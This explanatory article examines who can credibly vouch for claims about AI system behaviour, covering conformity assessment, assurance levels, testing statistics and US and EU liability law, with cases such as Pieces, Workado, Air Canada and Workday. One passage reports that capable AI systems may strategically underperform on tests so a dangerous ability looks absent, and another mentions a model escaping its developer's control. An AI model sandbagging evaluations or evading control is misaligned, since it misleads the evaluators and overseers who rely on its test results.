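# Who can be held accountable for vouching that an AI system behaves as claimed

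## What does it mean to vouch for an AI system?

Organisations that build, sell and check AI systems make many statements about how those systems behave. A developer, the organisation that trains or substantially extends a model, publishes test results when it releases the model. A deployer, which uses the model in a product or a decision, tells customers that the product is accurate or safe. Auditors, testing laboratories, engineers and expert witnesses make such statements too. Hospitals, employers, insurers and courts rely on these statements but mostly cannot check them, because much of the evidence is confidential and takes an expert to read.

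Someone who vouches for an AI system makes a statement about its behaviour, intends others to rely on it, and answers for it if it is false. Publishing a test score does not meet this definition. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separates testing from attestation. A test produces information about a product. An attestation is a statement that the product meets its requirements, issued only after someone has reviewed the evidence and made a decision.

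Suppose a company sells a medical assistant, a chatbot that answers patients' health questions, and advertises that it gives seriously harmful advice in fewer than 1 in 100,000 conversations. At least one real company has made a very similar claim. A hospital considering the assistant for its patients wants to know who could sign a statement vouching for the claim, and how much assurance that signature would provide.

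### A false statement and a harmful system

A patient who is injured by following the assistant's bad advice has a complaint about the injury, whether or not they ever saw the advertised rate. The argument will be over whether the product was defective or someone was careless, and whether that caused the harm. The hospital's complaint, by contrast, is that it bought the assistant because it relied on a false claim by the company.

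Either complaint can arise without the other. If the assistant holds a million conversations a year at just under the advertised rate, about ten of them will contain seriously harmful advice, and patients may be hurt even though the statement is true. If the real rate is 5 in 100,000 but nurses catch every bad answer before a patient acts on it, nobody is injured. The hospital has still paid for a product that gives seriously harmful advice at least five times as often as advertised. Because vouching concerns the statement, a party that neither built nor ran the system, such as an auditor, can be held accountable for it.

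### Four kinds of claim

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, define a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular object. For AI systems the property is usually one of four:

- Capability: what the system can or cannot do when someone tries to make it. Example: "The assistant cannot give a novice working instructions for making a nerve agent."
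- Behaviour: what the system does or does not do under stated conditions. The 1-in-100,000 sentence is a behavioural claim.
- Safeguards: how well the protections around the model work. Example: "A filter stops 99 percent of requests for lethal doses before they reach the model."
- The developer's own processes: what people at the company do. Example: "No new version goes to patients until two physicians have reviewed the test results."

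Each kind of claim needs its own evidence. A checker can test the process claim much as a financial auditor would, with records and interviews. Testing the behavioural claim requires a large sample of realistic conversations, and testing the safeguard claim requires people who try hard to get past the filter. It is hard to show that a system lacks a capability, because a tester who fails to draw out the nerve-agent recipe may not have tried the right approach. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds that as systems grow more capable, they become more likely to underperform strategically, which would make a dangerous ability look absent.

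Evidence for one claim may also be weak evidence for another. Brundage and colleagues point out that strong controls can keep risk low even when the underlying model has worrying abilities. They also point out that a model that refuses harmful requests in a simple chat may still enable harm once someone connects it to tools and gives it a long task.

### How a trained model differs from a bridge or a set of accounts

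An engineer who signs for a bridge has a design that states the loads the bridge must carry. An accountant who signs a company's accounts applies a rulebook to a year that has already ended. According to Lee and colleagues, traditional safety engineering assumes that the same inputs produce the same outputs, that engineers can list the hazards systematically, and that the safety case for a validated system largely holds until the next design change.

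Trained models disrupt all of this because nobody writes down in advance how the medical assistant should answer every description of chest pain. Developers train the underlying model on vast amounts of data with a simple objective, such as predicting the next fragment of text, and discover afterwards what it can do. In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, a keynote to software engineers, Shaw (2026) concludes that assurance can only be probabilistic, because the outputs are sophisticated predictions that are "probably approximately correct", a phrase Shaw takes from the computer scientist Leslie Valiant.

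Behaviour also depends on the input, including its wording. A user who asks the assistant to play a character may get an answer that a plain question would not have produced. Lee and colleagues note that only tests that resemble real use reveal such weaknesses.

AI systems also change after release. Brundage and colleagues use the term "configuration drift" for changes around a model but not to the model itself, such as new standing instructions, a looser filter, a different search source, or an extra tool. Any of these can alter the risk, so an audit conclusion that was accurate when it was issued may mislead within days or weeks. A deployer that uses another company's model has even less control, because that company may update the model without notice.

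It is debatable how much of this is new. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) points out that conventional software, such as operating systems and databases, has a long history of surprising behaviour. Even formal verification, a mathematical check of software against its specification, relies on strong assumptions and does not cover interactions between components. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) attributes much of the difficulty in automated driving to the open world in which the car has to operate, whatever kind of software steers it. Shaw gives an example that did not involve a trained model. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a flawed configuration file that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike first said, in Shaw's paraphrase, that it had validated the code in February and had released only data the night before.

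So part of the difference is one of degree, but the missing specification is harder to dismiss. Without a document setting out what the assistant should do, whoever makes the claim has to state the conditions under which it holds, in enough detail for someone else to check.

### First, second and third parties

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for testing and certification, classifies checks by who carries them out. The organisation that provides the product, here the assistant's maker, carries out first-party checks. Someone with a user's interest in the product carries out second-party checks, such as the hospital running its own trial before buying. The standard also puts purchasing agents and consumer-protection regulators in this group. A body that is independent of the provider and has no user interest, such as an outside laboratory, carries out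 third-party checks.

Under the same standard, an outside consultant who works on the provider's behalf and under its control is still doing first-party work. By the same logic, a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards at release, is a first-party statement even where it quotes outside testers.

Carnahan and Phelps say that a first-party declaration, made by the supplier itself, is generally used when the consequences of failure are low, when there are suitable penalties for selling a product that falls short, or when such products can be taken off the market. The consequences of failure are not low for an AI medical assistant, so a declaration from its maker would have to rely on the penalties and the means of withdrawal.

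### Four tests for a credible voucher

The value of anyone's word about an AI system depends on their competence, access to evidence, independence, and exposure to a penalty if they are wrong. The first three are already requirements for accountants. IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the international standard for assurance on matters other than historical financial information, allows practitioners to accept an engagement only if they have no reason to doubt their independence, have a competent team, and expect to obtain the evidence they need. Penalties come mostly from outside the standard, through courts, licensing bodies and the loss of future business.

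Competence means knowing the subject as well as how to check claims. A large accounting firm could pass the other three tests by having no ties to the assistant's maker, full access to the maker's records and a real prospect of being sued if its opinion is wrong. Its opinion would still be worth little if nobody on the team could tell whether the test conversations resemble what patients actually type.

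A group of physicians and machine-learning researchers might have the knowledge, no stake in the result, and a contract that makes them liable for careless errors. But they lack sufficient access if they can reach the assistant only through its public website, because they cannot see the conversation logs or learn which version they are testing. Accountants have a rule for this situation. They must turn down an engagement if the client restricts the work so tightly that they expect to disclaim any conclusion, unless the law requires them to accept it.

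The maker of the assistant has the opposite problem, a lack of independence. It employs the experts, holds all the logs and can be sued for false advertising, but it earns money when hospitals believe the claim. Brundage and colleagues describe this as a general problem in AI assessment, where company statements may draw on inside access but lack credibility, while outsiders may be free of conflicts of interest but often lack the access.

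Independence involves more than ownership and pay. ISO/IEC defines it as freedom from another party's control, and defines impartiality separately as objectivity about the outcome. A rival chatbot company is independent of an assistant's maker but not impartial, because it would like the assistant to fail. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), independence also depends on whether the tester shares a "substrate" with the system under test, which is a concern when one AI model scores another. New York City has required independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, but its legal definition of an independent auditor doesn't cover the substrate or the strength of the evidence. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of work on audits of integrated AI systems, found that most of the audits had no external, independent auditor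 and that over half of the documents specified no explicit auditor role. About two-thirds of those audits were concepts or proposals, so the finding is better evidence of a young field than of what commercial auditors do.

Lastly, suppose a small non-profit evaluator has excellent staff, complete access and no money from the industry. Its report disclaims all liability, it has no licence to lose, and it has too few assets to be worth suing. So it fails the test of exposure to a penalty. Its assessment may well be right, but the hospital could recover nothing if it were wrong.

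Reputation can fill some of that gap. *AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher 2026) sets out the standard theory from financial markets, which is that an auditor with many clients has more to lose from a damaged reputation than it could gain by covering for any one of them. It also lists cases where the theory fails, such as when the market cannot reliably detect an auditor's failure, or when one client's fees are worth more to the auditor than its wider reputation. The first problem looks likely for the medical assistant, because a hospital that hosts 20,000 conversations a year could hardly tell a rate of 1 in 100,000 from a rate of 3 in 100,000.

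### Limited and reasonable assurance

Vouching can also be stronger or weaker. The IAASB standard defines two levels of assurance that accountants offer. In a reasonable assurance engagement, the practitioner reduces the risk of endorsing a materially wrong statement to an acceptably low level, then gives a positive opinion, such as "in our opinion, the company has fairly stated the rate of harmful advice." In a limited assurance engagement, the practitioner does less work, accepts a higher risk, and reports only whether anything came to their attention that suggests a material misstatement.

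Limited and reasonable assurance also require different work. For limited assurance, the practitioner has to consider the process the company used to produce its figure. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner has to evaluate the controls over that process and confirm, not only by asking the staff, that the company has put them in place.

Readers can easily overestimate what limited assurance establishes. A tester who runs 1,000 conversations has about a 90 percent chance of seeing no serious harm even if the true rate is ten times the advertised one. A sound test of the claim would take hundreds of thousands of conversations. The IAASB requires limited assurance to raise users' confidence to a degree that is "clearly more than inconsequential", which a thousand conversations without serious harm would hardly do. Brundage and colleagues have adapted the idea of graded confidence to AI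 developers in a scale of four AI Assurance Levels.

### What someone would have to settle before signing

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas firm whose software drafts clinical notes and summaries for hospital staff, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" (hallucinations are incorrect or misleading outputs) of less than 1 per 100,000. The Texas attorney general alleged that the company's accuracy claims were false or misleading, and the two sides settled in September 2024. Healthcare Dive reported that Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its error rate. According to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024), for five years Pieces must either publish the definition of any such metric and how it is calculated, or hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim.

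A definition and a method are what the medical assistant's sentence lacks. Before anyone could sign it, the parties would have to fix at least five things:

- The model version. "The assistant" has to mean one model with one set of instructions, filters and reference sources. A signature on version 4.1 says nothing about version 4.2.
- The user population. Adults with colds and parents of sick newborns ask different questions. The mix of conversations matters too: if nine in ten are about booking appointments, the rate among the medical ones could be ten times the headline figure.
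- The definition of harm. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a safety standard for coffee pots that covers the cord and leaves out the heating element. A definition that counted wrong doses but ignored advice to stay at home during a heart attack would have the same defect.
- The time period. A rate needs a start and an end, and patients' questions in a flu season differ from those in July.
- Who judges. Physicians will disagree about borderline answers. An automated grader that misses half of the harmful ones will report half the true rate.

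With these details filled in, the claim might read: "Adult patients at twelve named hospitals used version 4.1 of the assistant, in the configuration on file, from January to June 2026. In fewer than 1 in 100,000 of their conversations about symptoms or treatment, it gave advice that at least two of three physicians with no ties to the company judged likely to cause death, hospital admission or lasting injury."

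The statement covers six months in the past, but the hospital wants to know about next year's patients. ISO/IEC distinguishes verification, which confirms that a statement about past events or results is true, from validation, which confirms that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. A competent outsider with the logs could verify the rate for the six months. For next year, the most anyone could sign is that the rate will plausibly hold as long as the version, the configuration and the patients stay much the same.

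## What happens to a developer whose claims about its own model are false?

The maker of the medical assistant could check almost everything in the rewritten claim, but it decides which results outsiders see. Suppose the true rate of serious harm is 2 in 100,000, twice the advertised ceiling, and the company runs ten tests of 50,000 conversations each. Each test has about a 37 percent chance of showing no serious harm, and the chance that at least one of the ten shows none is about 99 percent. The company could publish only that test without misstating any of its figures.

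A hospital reading the published test could not detect the other nine. Its trust in the developer therefore has to rest partly on what the law does to a developer that misleads. In the United States several bodies of law apply to the statement itself:

| Law | Who can bring a case | What they must prove | What the developer risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal consumer protection (FTC Act) | The Federal Trade Commission | A claim likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them, or a claim made without adequate evidence; intent is irrelevant | An order, fines for breaking it, sometimes a payment |
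| State consumer protection (Texas) | The attorney general; also customers, but not businesses with assets of $25 million or more | A false, misleading or deceptive act; customers must also show reliance and loss | Up to $10,000 per violation; damages to customers |
| Securities fraud (Rule 10b-5) | The Securities and Exchange Commission; investors who traded; prosecutors | A materially false or misleading statement, made knowingly or recklessly, in connection with trading; investors must also show reliance and loss | Civil penalties and damages; prison for individuals in criminal cases |
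| California's SB 53 | The state attorney general | A materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or about following the developer's own safety framework | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Warranty | The buyer | A factual promise that was part of the bargain, and a product that fell short of it; fault is irrelevant | Damages, up to any cap in the contract |

### Two accuracy claims

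The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, can act against a company that had no good evidence for a claim when it made it. That was part of its case against Workado, which sold a tool for telling AI-written text from human writing. *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), the FTC's summary of its complaint and proposed order, reports that Workado claimed over 98 percent accuracy across all types of AI-generated text. According to the complaint, the model behind the tool could classify only academic writing accurately, but Workado's users were submitting marketing copy. On non-academic AI text, the model did little better than chance and was right about 53 percent of the time.

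Workado settled, and the order became final on 28 August 2025, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. The order bars Workado from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence. The company must keep that evidence, describe it online within a day of making a claim, and email customers about the settlement. None of the order's nine provisions requires a payment.

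Pieces Technologies, a hospital-software firm, advertised fewer than 1 severe hallucination per 100,000. In its 2024 press release on its settlement with Pieces, the Texas Attorney General's office called the company's metrics "likely inaccurate" but gave no rate of its own. Pieces stood by its figure and told The HIPAA Journal that no industry-wide system existed for classifying hallucinations by risk in summaries of hospital patients (*Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*). Until people agree on what "severe" means, neither side can show that the other is wrong. Pieces paid nothing, although Texas law allowed civil penalties, according to Privacy World (2024), a law firm's blog.

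About a hundred texts are enough to tell 98 percent accuracy from 53 percent. Testing an error rate as low as the one Pieces advertised takes far more examples, and doctors to judge them, so a regulator that had to measure it would rarely bring a case. The FTC's evidence rule avoids much of this difficulty because the agency can ask what evidence the company had when it made the claim. For the medical assistant, it could demand all ten tests.

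The FTC has limited power to make companies pay. A company that breaks an FTC order faces civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation, but a first deception usually carries no fine. In 2021 the Supreme Court also removed the agency's easiest way to get refunds for customers. Settlements still sometimes include a payment. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000 over false claims about an AI-powered marketing service called "Active Listening".

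### The FTC's investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI

Workado and Pieces are small firms, but in 2026 the FTC turned to the largest developers. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported on 30 September that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an outside organisation that evaluates frontier models. According to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, an FTC spokesperson confirmed two weeks later that the agency had subpoenaed the two developers over possible consumer-protection violations.

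On 26 October the FTC went further and demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). The document demands run to 50 pages for each company and cover security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. The agency could use the incident records and marketing materials to compare what a developer told customers with what the developer knew. The demands are not charges, but Anthropic has told prospective investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

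It is unclear how broadly the FTC will define deception. In July 2026 it proposed a policy under which companies that steer a model's outputs to comply with state AI laws risk deceiving consumers, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. If the policy were adopted, a developer could face a federal deception case for doing what a state required. Deception law is broad enough to cover the selective publication of test results, but that breadth also gives whoever runs the agency a great deal of discretion.

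### What developers tell investors

Enforcers use the term "AI washing" for exaggerating how much AI a product uses or what it can do. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced settlements with two investment advisers over their claims about AI. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000. Those cases relied on rules for investment advisers, which can be violated through carelessness alone.

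In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud. Saniger had raised more than $40 million after telling investors that Nate's AI could complete online purchases without human help, except in unusual cases. Prosecutors said the true automation rate was effectively zero and that contractors, many of them in the Philippines, were completing the orders by hand.

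A company may also avoid a fine partly because its finances are weak. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation, which sold voice software for drive-through restaurants, had misled investors by claiming that its product eliminated human order-taking, when people were helping with most orders. The SEC imposed no fine, partly because of Presto's financial condition.

In the Nate and Presto cases, the main dispute was whether a machine was doing the work, which someone could check by visiting a call centre. A false safety claim about a frontier model would be harder to punish as fraud, because the SEC or the investor must show that the company knew the claim was false or was reckless about it. A developer that believed its own flawed test would have a good defence. Developers face more risk once their shares trade publicly, because a false statement about a model can then move the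 share price and give shareholders a loss to sue over. Liability is stricter for false statements in offering documents, and it can extend to accountants whose opinions appear in them. None of these cases compensates a customer, such as a hospital, that bought the product but not the shares.

### California's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk

California's AI safety law SB 53, in force since January 2026, bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also may not make such statements about whether they follow their published safety frameworks. The law exempts statements "made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances", as quoted in the guide *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*.

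A developer must meet both conditions, so one that is sincere but careless is not protected. A developer that ran ten tests and reported only the one favorable result could hardly meet either condition. One that tested carefully, found no dangerous ability and later turned out to be wrong would probably meet both. Because tests for dangerous abilities can fail without anyone noticing, the exception may protect many statements that turn out to be false.

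SB 53 would not cover the medical assistant, because the assistant would harm patients one at a time. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes only single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and only if the harm happens in certain ways, such as a model helping with biological weapons or escaping its developer's control.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, amendments to the bill added the good-faith exception and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. For a developer just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue. New York and Illinois have similar bans, which take effect in January 2027. The law firm Wilson Sonsini reports that both states allow penalties of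 up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and expressly rule out private lawsuits.

Enforcement therefore depends on state attorneys general, who must first discover that a statement is false. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a bargain in which the state trusts developers to manage risks and disclose their evidence, because they hold much of the expertise, and gives government bodies the power to check. California's ability to check is still growing. In Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta described an AI accountability programme that was still being built in February.

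The same month, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI disputes this. The attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it could not confirm or deny any investigation.

Employees may provide better evidence than outside inspection. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that they can now tell the authorities when a large developer makes materially false statements about its framework. An employee who had seen all ten tests could quickly expose the selective report. But the amendments removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, according to the committee's analysis, and a contractor may have run the tests.

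### Warranties and disclaimers

Warranty law is better suited to compensating the hospital than these laws, which are not designed for that purpose. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, the sales law that nearly every US state has adopted, a factual statement that becomes part of the bargain is an express warranty. The seller doesn't have to use the word "warranty" or know that the statement is false. "Fewer than 1 in 100,000" is specific enough to count, but a court might dismiss "highly accurate" as sales talk.

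The hospital would still face obstacles. The code covers goods, and courts disagree about whether software that runs on the seller's servers counts as a good. If it doesn't, the hospital has to rely on general contract law. Contracts also commonly state that the signed document is the whole agreement, which can keep the hospital from relying on a figure that appeared only in an advertisement. Even where a disclaimer cannot cancel a specific promise in the contract, the seller can usually cap the damages.

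A developer may promise ordinary users very little. In its 2025 consumer terms, OpenAI offered its services "as is", capped its liability at the greater of $100 or the previous year's fees, and told users not to treat the output as a substitute for professional advice. A hospital has more bargaining power than an individual user and can insist that the contract include the rate, its definition and a meaningful damages cap.

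### Who signs for the company

Many teams contribute to a system card, and the developer publishes it in the company's name. If the card is false, anyone who wants to hold a person responsible has to work out who knew what. The case against Saniger was simpler because he was the founder and had pitched to investors himself.

Congress dealt with this problem for company accounts in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the frauds at Enron and WorldCom. A listed company's chief executive and finance chief must each sign its annual and quarterly reports, certifying that, to their knowledge, the report contains no materially untrue statement and the accounts fairly present the company's condition. They also take responsibility for the internal controls meant to keep the figures reliable, and certify that they have recently evaluated those controls and told the auditors about serious weaknesses.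 An officer who knowingly certifies a non-compliant report faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine, or up to 20 years and $5 million if the false certification is wilful.

Requiring executives to sign does not guarantee convictions. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, the first chief executive tried under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, was acquitted in 2005 even though five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty. But executives who have to sign have a reason to ask questions first, and many now make the managers below them sign similar statements.

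A chief executive of an AI company could not honestly certify that a model will never help someone make a nerve agent. Officers can certify financial accounts because they have accounting rules to follow and outside auditors who check the figures. AI developers have no settled equivalent of either. An officer could certify a claim about process, such as that the system card reports every test the company ran on the released version, or that two physicians reviewed the results before release. With such a certificate, selectively reporting one clean test would have put the signer at personal risk.

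AI law has borrowed little from this model. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required a compliance statement signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. Wilson Sonsini's list of duties under the California, New York and Illinois laws does not include personal certification by an officer. California does require large developers to share employees' internal reports of danger with officers and directors every quarter, which makes it harder for either group to claim ignorance later.

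The EU's AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk, such as AI in some medical devices. The provider must declare in writing that the system meets the law's requirements, and the declaration must include the signatory's name and function. General-purpose models don't need this declaration. The EU has a voluntary code of practice for the most capable of those models, under which companies assign responsibility for severe risks to specific roles, such as head of research.

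Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risk, created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer, and in 2024 the company announced that its co-founder Jared Kaplan would take the job. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has an internal advisory group that makes recommendations and leaves decisions to the company's leadership. Such arrangements make someone answerable to colleagues and the board, but they do not create a legal penalty for a false system card. Even the Workado order requires the company's officers only to sign that they have received it, not to certify that the company's claims are true.

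### Liability without a false statement

In the United States, a patient injured by the assistant's bad advice can sue the developer for negligence. The patient must then show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the injury, as *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains. Product liability can be stricter, but according to the paper, US courts had mostly declined to treat software as a product unless it was built into a physical one. That may be changing, since in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed.

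The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product and its developer as a manufacturer. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that the developer was careless or made a false statement. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

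Three features matter for trained models:

- Evidence: once a claimant has a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and it will presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.
- Updates: a manufacturer remains liable for defects that arise after the sale from updates under its control, or from its failure to supply updates needed for safety.
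- Contracts: a manufacturer cannot exclude or limit this liability in its terms of service.

An advertised harm rate could still matter, because the way a company presents a product affects how much safety people may expect from it. But under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, property damage or data loss, along with the losses that follow, so the hospital that overpaid for a product worse than advertised has no claim.

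Courts have yet to decide whether the medical assistant's advice should be treated as part of the software or as information. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product merely because its health column told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. The new directive still excludes information as such, so the assistant's maker would argue that a patient's complaint is about information, while the patient would argue that the software is defective. Manufacturers also have a defence if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may limit it. Developers of models with unexpected behaviour are likely to try this defence.

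### Do penalties make developers say less?

Most of the US rules punish statements, so developers may find it easiest to comply by making fewer of them. Pieces and Workado could both satisfy their settlements on accuracy claims by dropping the numbers from their advertising. A developer that replaces "fewer than 1 in 100,000" with "highly accurate" lowers its legal risk and tells the hospital less. Securities law has a similar gap. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that under the rule against misleading statements, investors cannot sue over pure silence, only over omissions that make the company's statements misleading.

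The usual reply to this argument is that developers have a duty to disclose. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and a report when they release a new frontier model. Failing to publish carries the same maximum penalty as making a false statement, so a developer can't avoid penalties by staying silent. This reply holds only where the duty is specific. Developers write their own frameworks, and a vague commitment is hard to break. They may also redact what they publish if they can justify doing so, for example to protect trade secrets or cybersecurity.

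Liability for defects changes the incentive, because a developer that stays silent still pays if its product injures someone. The developer may even have a reason to publish more about what the product cannot do safely, since patients can expect less of a product whose limits they know. However, a warning does not free the developer from liability for a product that is otherwise defective. The directive does not require anyone to publish a harm rate, and none of the disclosure duties described here would make the medical assistant's developer publish one, so a hospital that wants the figure will have to refuse to buy without it.

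## How far can a deployer vouch for a model it did not build?

Once a hospital buys the medical assistant and offers it to patients, the patients rely on the hospital's word as well as the maker's. Unlike the maker, the hospital knows who its patients are, which instructions and reference documents its staff have added and, if the contract gives it the logs, what the assistant told each person. It also learns what happened to patients afterwards. If a patient asks about chest pain on Monday and arrives by ambulance on Tuesday, the hospital can connect the two events, which the maker usually cannot do.

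But the hospital cannot see how the developer trained the model, or any tests the developer kept private. It may not even know that the model has changed. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 on the same questions about whether numbers were prime. Accuracy fell from 84 percent to 51 percent. Customers whose software requested "GPT-4" without specifying a version moved to the newer one automatically. Developers often let customers stay on a specific version, but they eventually retire it.

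### What a hospital's own data can support

A deployer may have enough data to refute a supplier's claim. Wong and colleagues tested a sepsis prediction tool from the health records company Epic on about 38,000 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). The tool scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the alert threshold the hospital used, the tool missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis.

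Sepsis occurred in about 7 percent of those stays, so the researchers had plenty of cases to count. The failure rate advertised for the medical assistant is far lower. If the hospital hosted 20,000 conversations a year, and its doctors read them all and found no serious harm, they could say with 95 percent confidence that the true rate was below about 1 in 6,700. To support "fewer than 1 in 100,000", they would need about 300,000 conversations without serious harm. Collecting that many would take 15 years, and the maker would have replaced the model long before then. Fifteen similar hospitals could do it in one year by pooling their logs, provided they all ran the same version in the same configuration.

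The hospital can therefore sign some statements honestly and not others:

| Statement | Can the hospital sign it? |
|---|---|
| "Our doctors read every conversation from January to June and judged none seriously harmful." | Yes, from its own logs |
| "A nurse reviews every flagged conversation within ten minutes." | Yes, from its own records |
| "The assistant gives seriously harmful advice in fewer than 1 in 100,000 conversations." | Only by attributing the figure to the maker |
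| "The assistant will be as safe next year." | Only if the maker gives notice of changes and the hospital tests again |
| "The developer found no dangerous behaviour in its internal tests." | No |

Many hospitals have not collected the evidence for even the modest statements. *Current Use And Evaluation Of Artificial Intelligence And Predictive Models In US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) analysed a 2023 survey in which 65 percent of hospitals reported using predictive models. Of those, 61 percent had checked a model's accuracy on their own data and 44 percent had checked for bias.

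### Air Canada and its chatbot

A deployer may have to answer for what a system tells customers even if the deployer never made a claim about the system's accuracy. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. Moffatt bought two flights, but the airline refused the refund because its actual policy excluded requests made after travel.

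In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation over a statement made by its chatbot. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it had been careless, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement and lost money. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It also saw no reason customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

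The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages. Its decision does not bind other courts, and it gives little guidance on how much testing would count as reasonable care, because Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot. A hospital that had tested its assistant thoroughly could still argue that it had not been careless, but it would have more trouble arguing that someone else was responsible for the assistant's statements.

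### Workday as the employers' agent

A US court has allowed job applicants to sue a supplier of hiring software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through a platform run by Workday, a personnel-software company, and got none of them. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. Mobley sued Workday for discrimination, and the company replied that the laws on employers did not cover it because it was a software vendor.

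In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), the US District Court for the Northern District of California let a discrimination case against Workday proceed. Federal discrimination laws define "employer" to include an employer's agents, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers delegated the rejection of candidates to its software. Judge Rita Lin asked Workday's lawyer to suppose that a vendor secretly built a tool to screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and that the employers using it had no idea. The lawyer agreed that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin concluded that without agency liability, it appeared that no one would be liable in that situation.

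In June 2026 Lin also allowed claims under California law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, explain that Workday's liability under that law does not depend on its customers', because the company answers for its own conduct. Workday denies the allegations. In a statement carried by Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), it said that its tools do not make hiring decisions and that it rigorously tests them to confirm they do not harm protected groups.

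The applicants cannot see those tests. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) describes a May 2026 order that let Workday withhold its bias-testing data under attorney-client privilege, because its lawyers had curated the data and used the results to give legal advice. Workday had published a fact sheet saying it tests for bias, but the judge held that mentioning the tests did not waive the privilege. The applicants also failed to get the customers' applicant data from Workday. Workday's contract leaves ownership of that data with the customer (CDF Labor Law, 2026), and some customers had told the applicants to ask Workday instead. A supplier can therefore advertise its bias testing while keeping the results out of court, and hundreds of employers hold the data needed to repeat the tests.

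In the latest ruling, in July 2026, Lin refused to let Workday immediately appeal an order allowing the applicants' age claims, according to Law360's timeline of the case, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The claims allege disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a group whether or not anyone intended it. More than 15,000 people have joined the claims.

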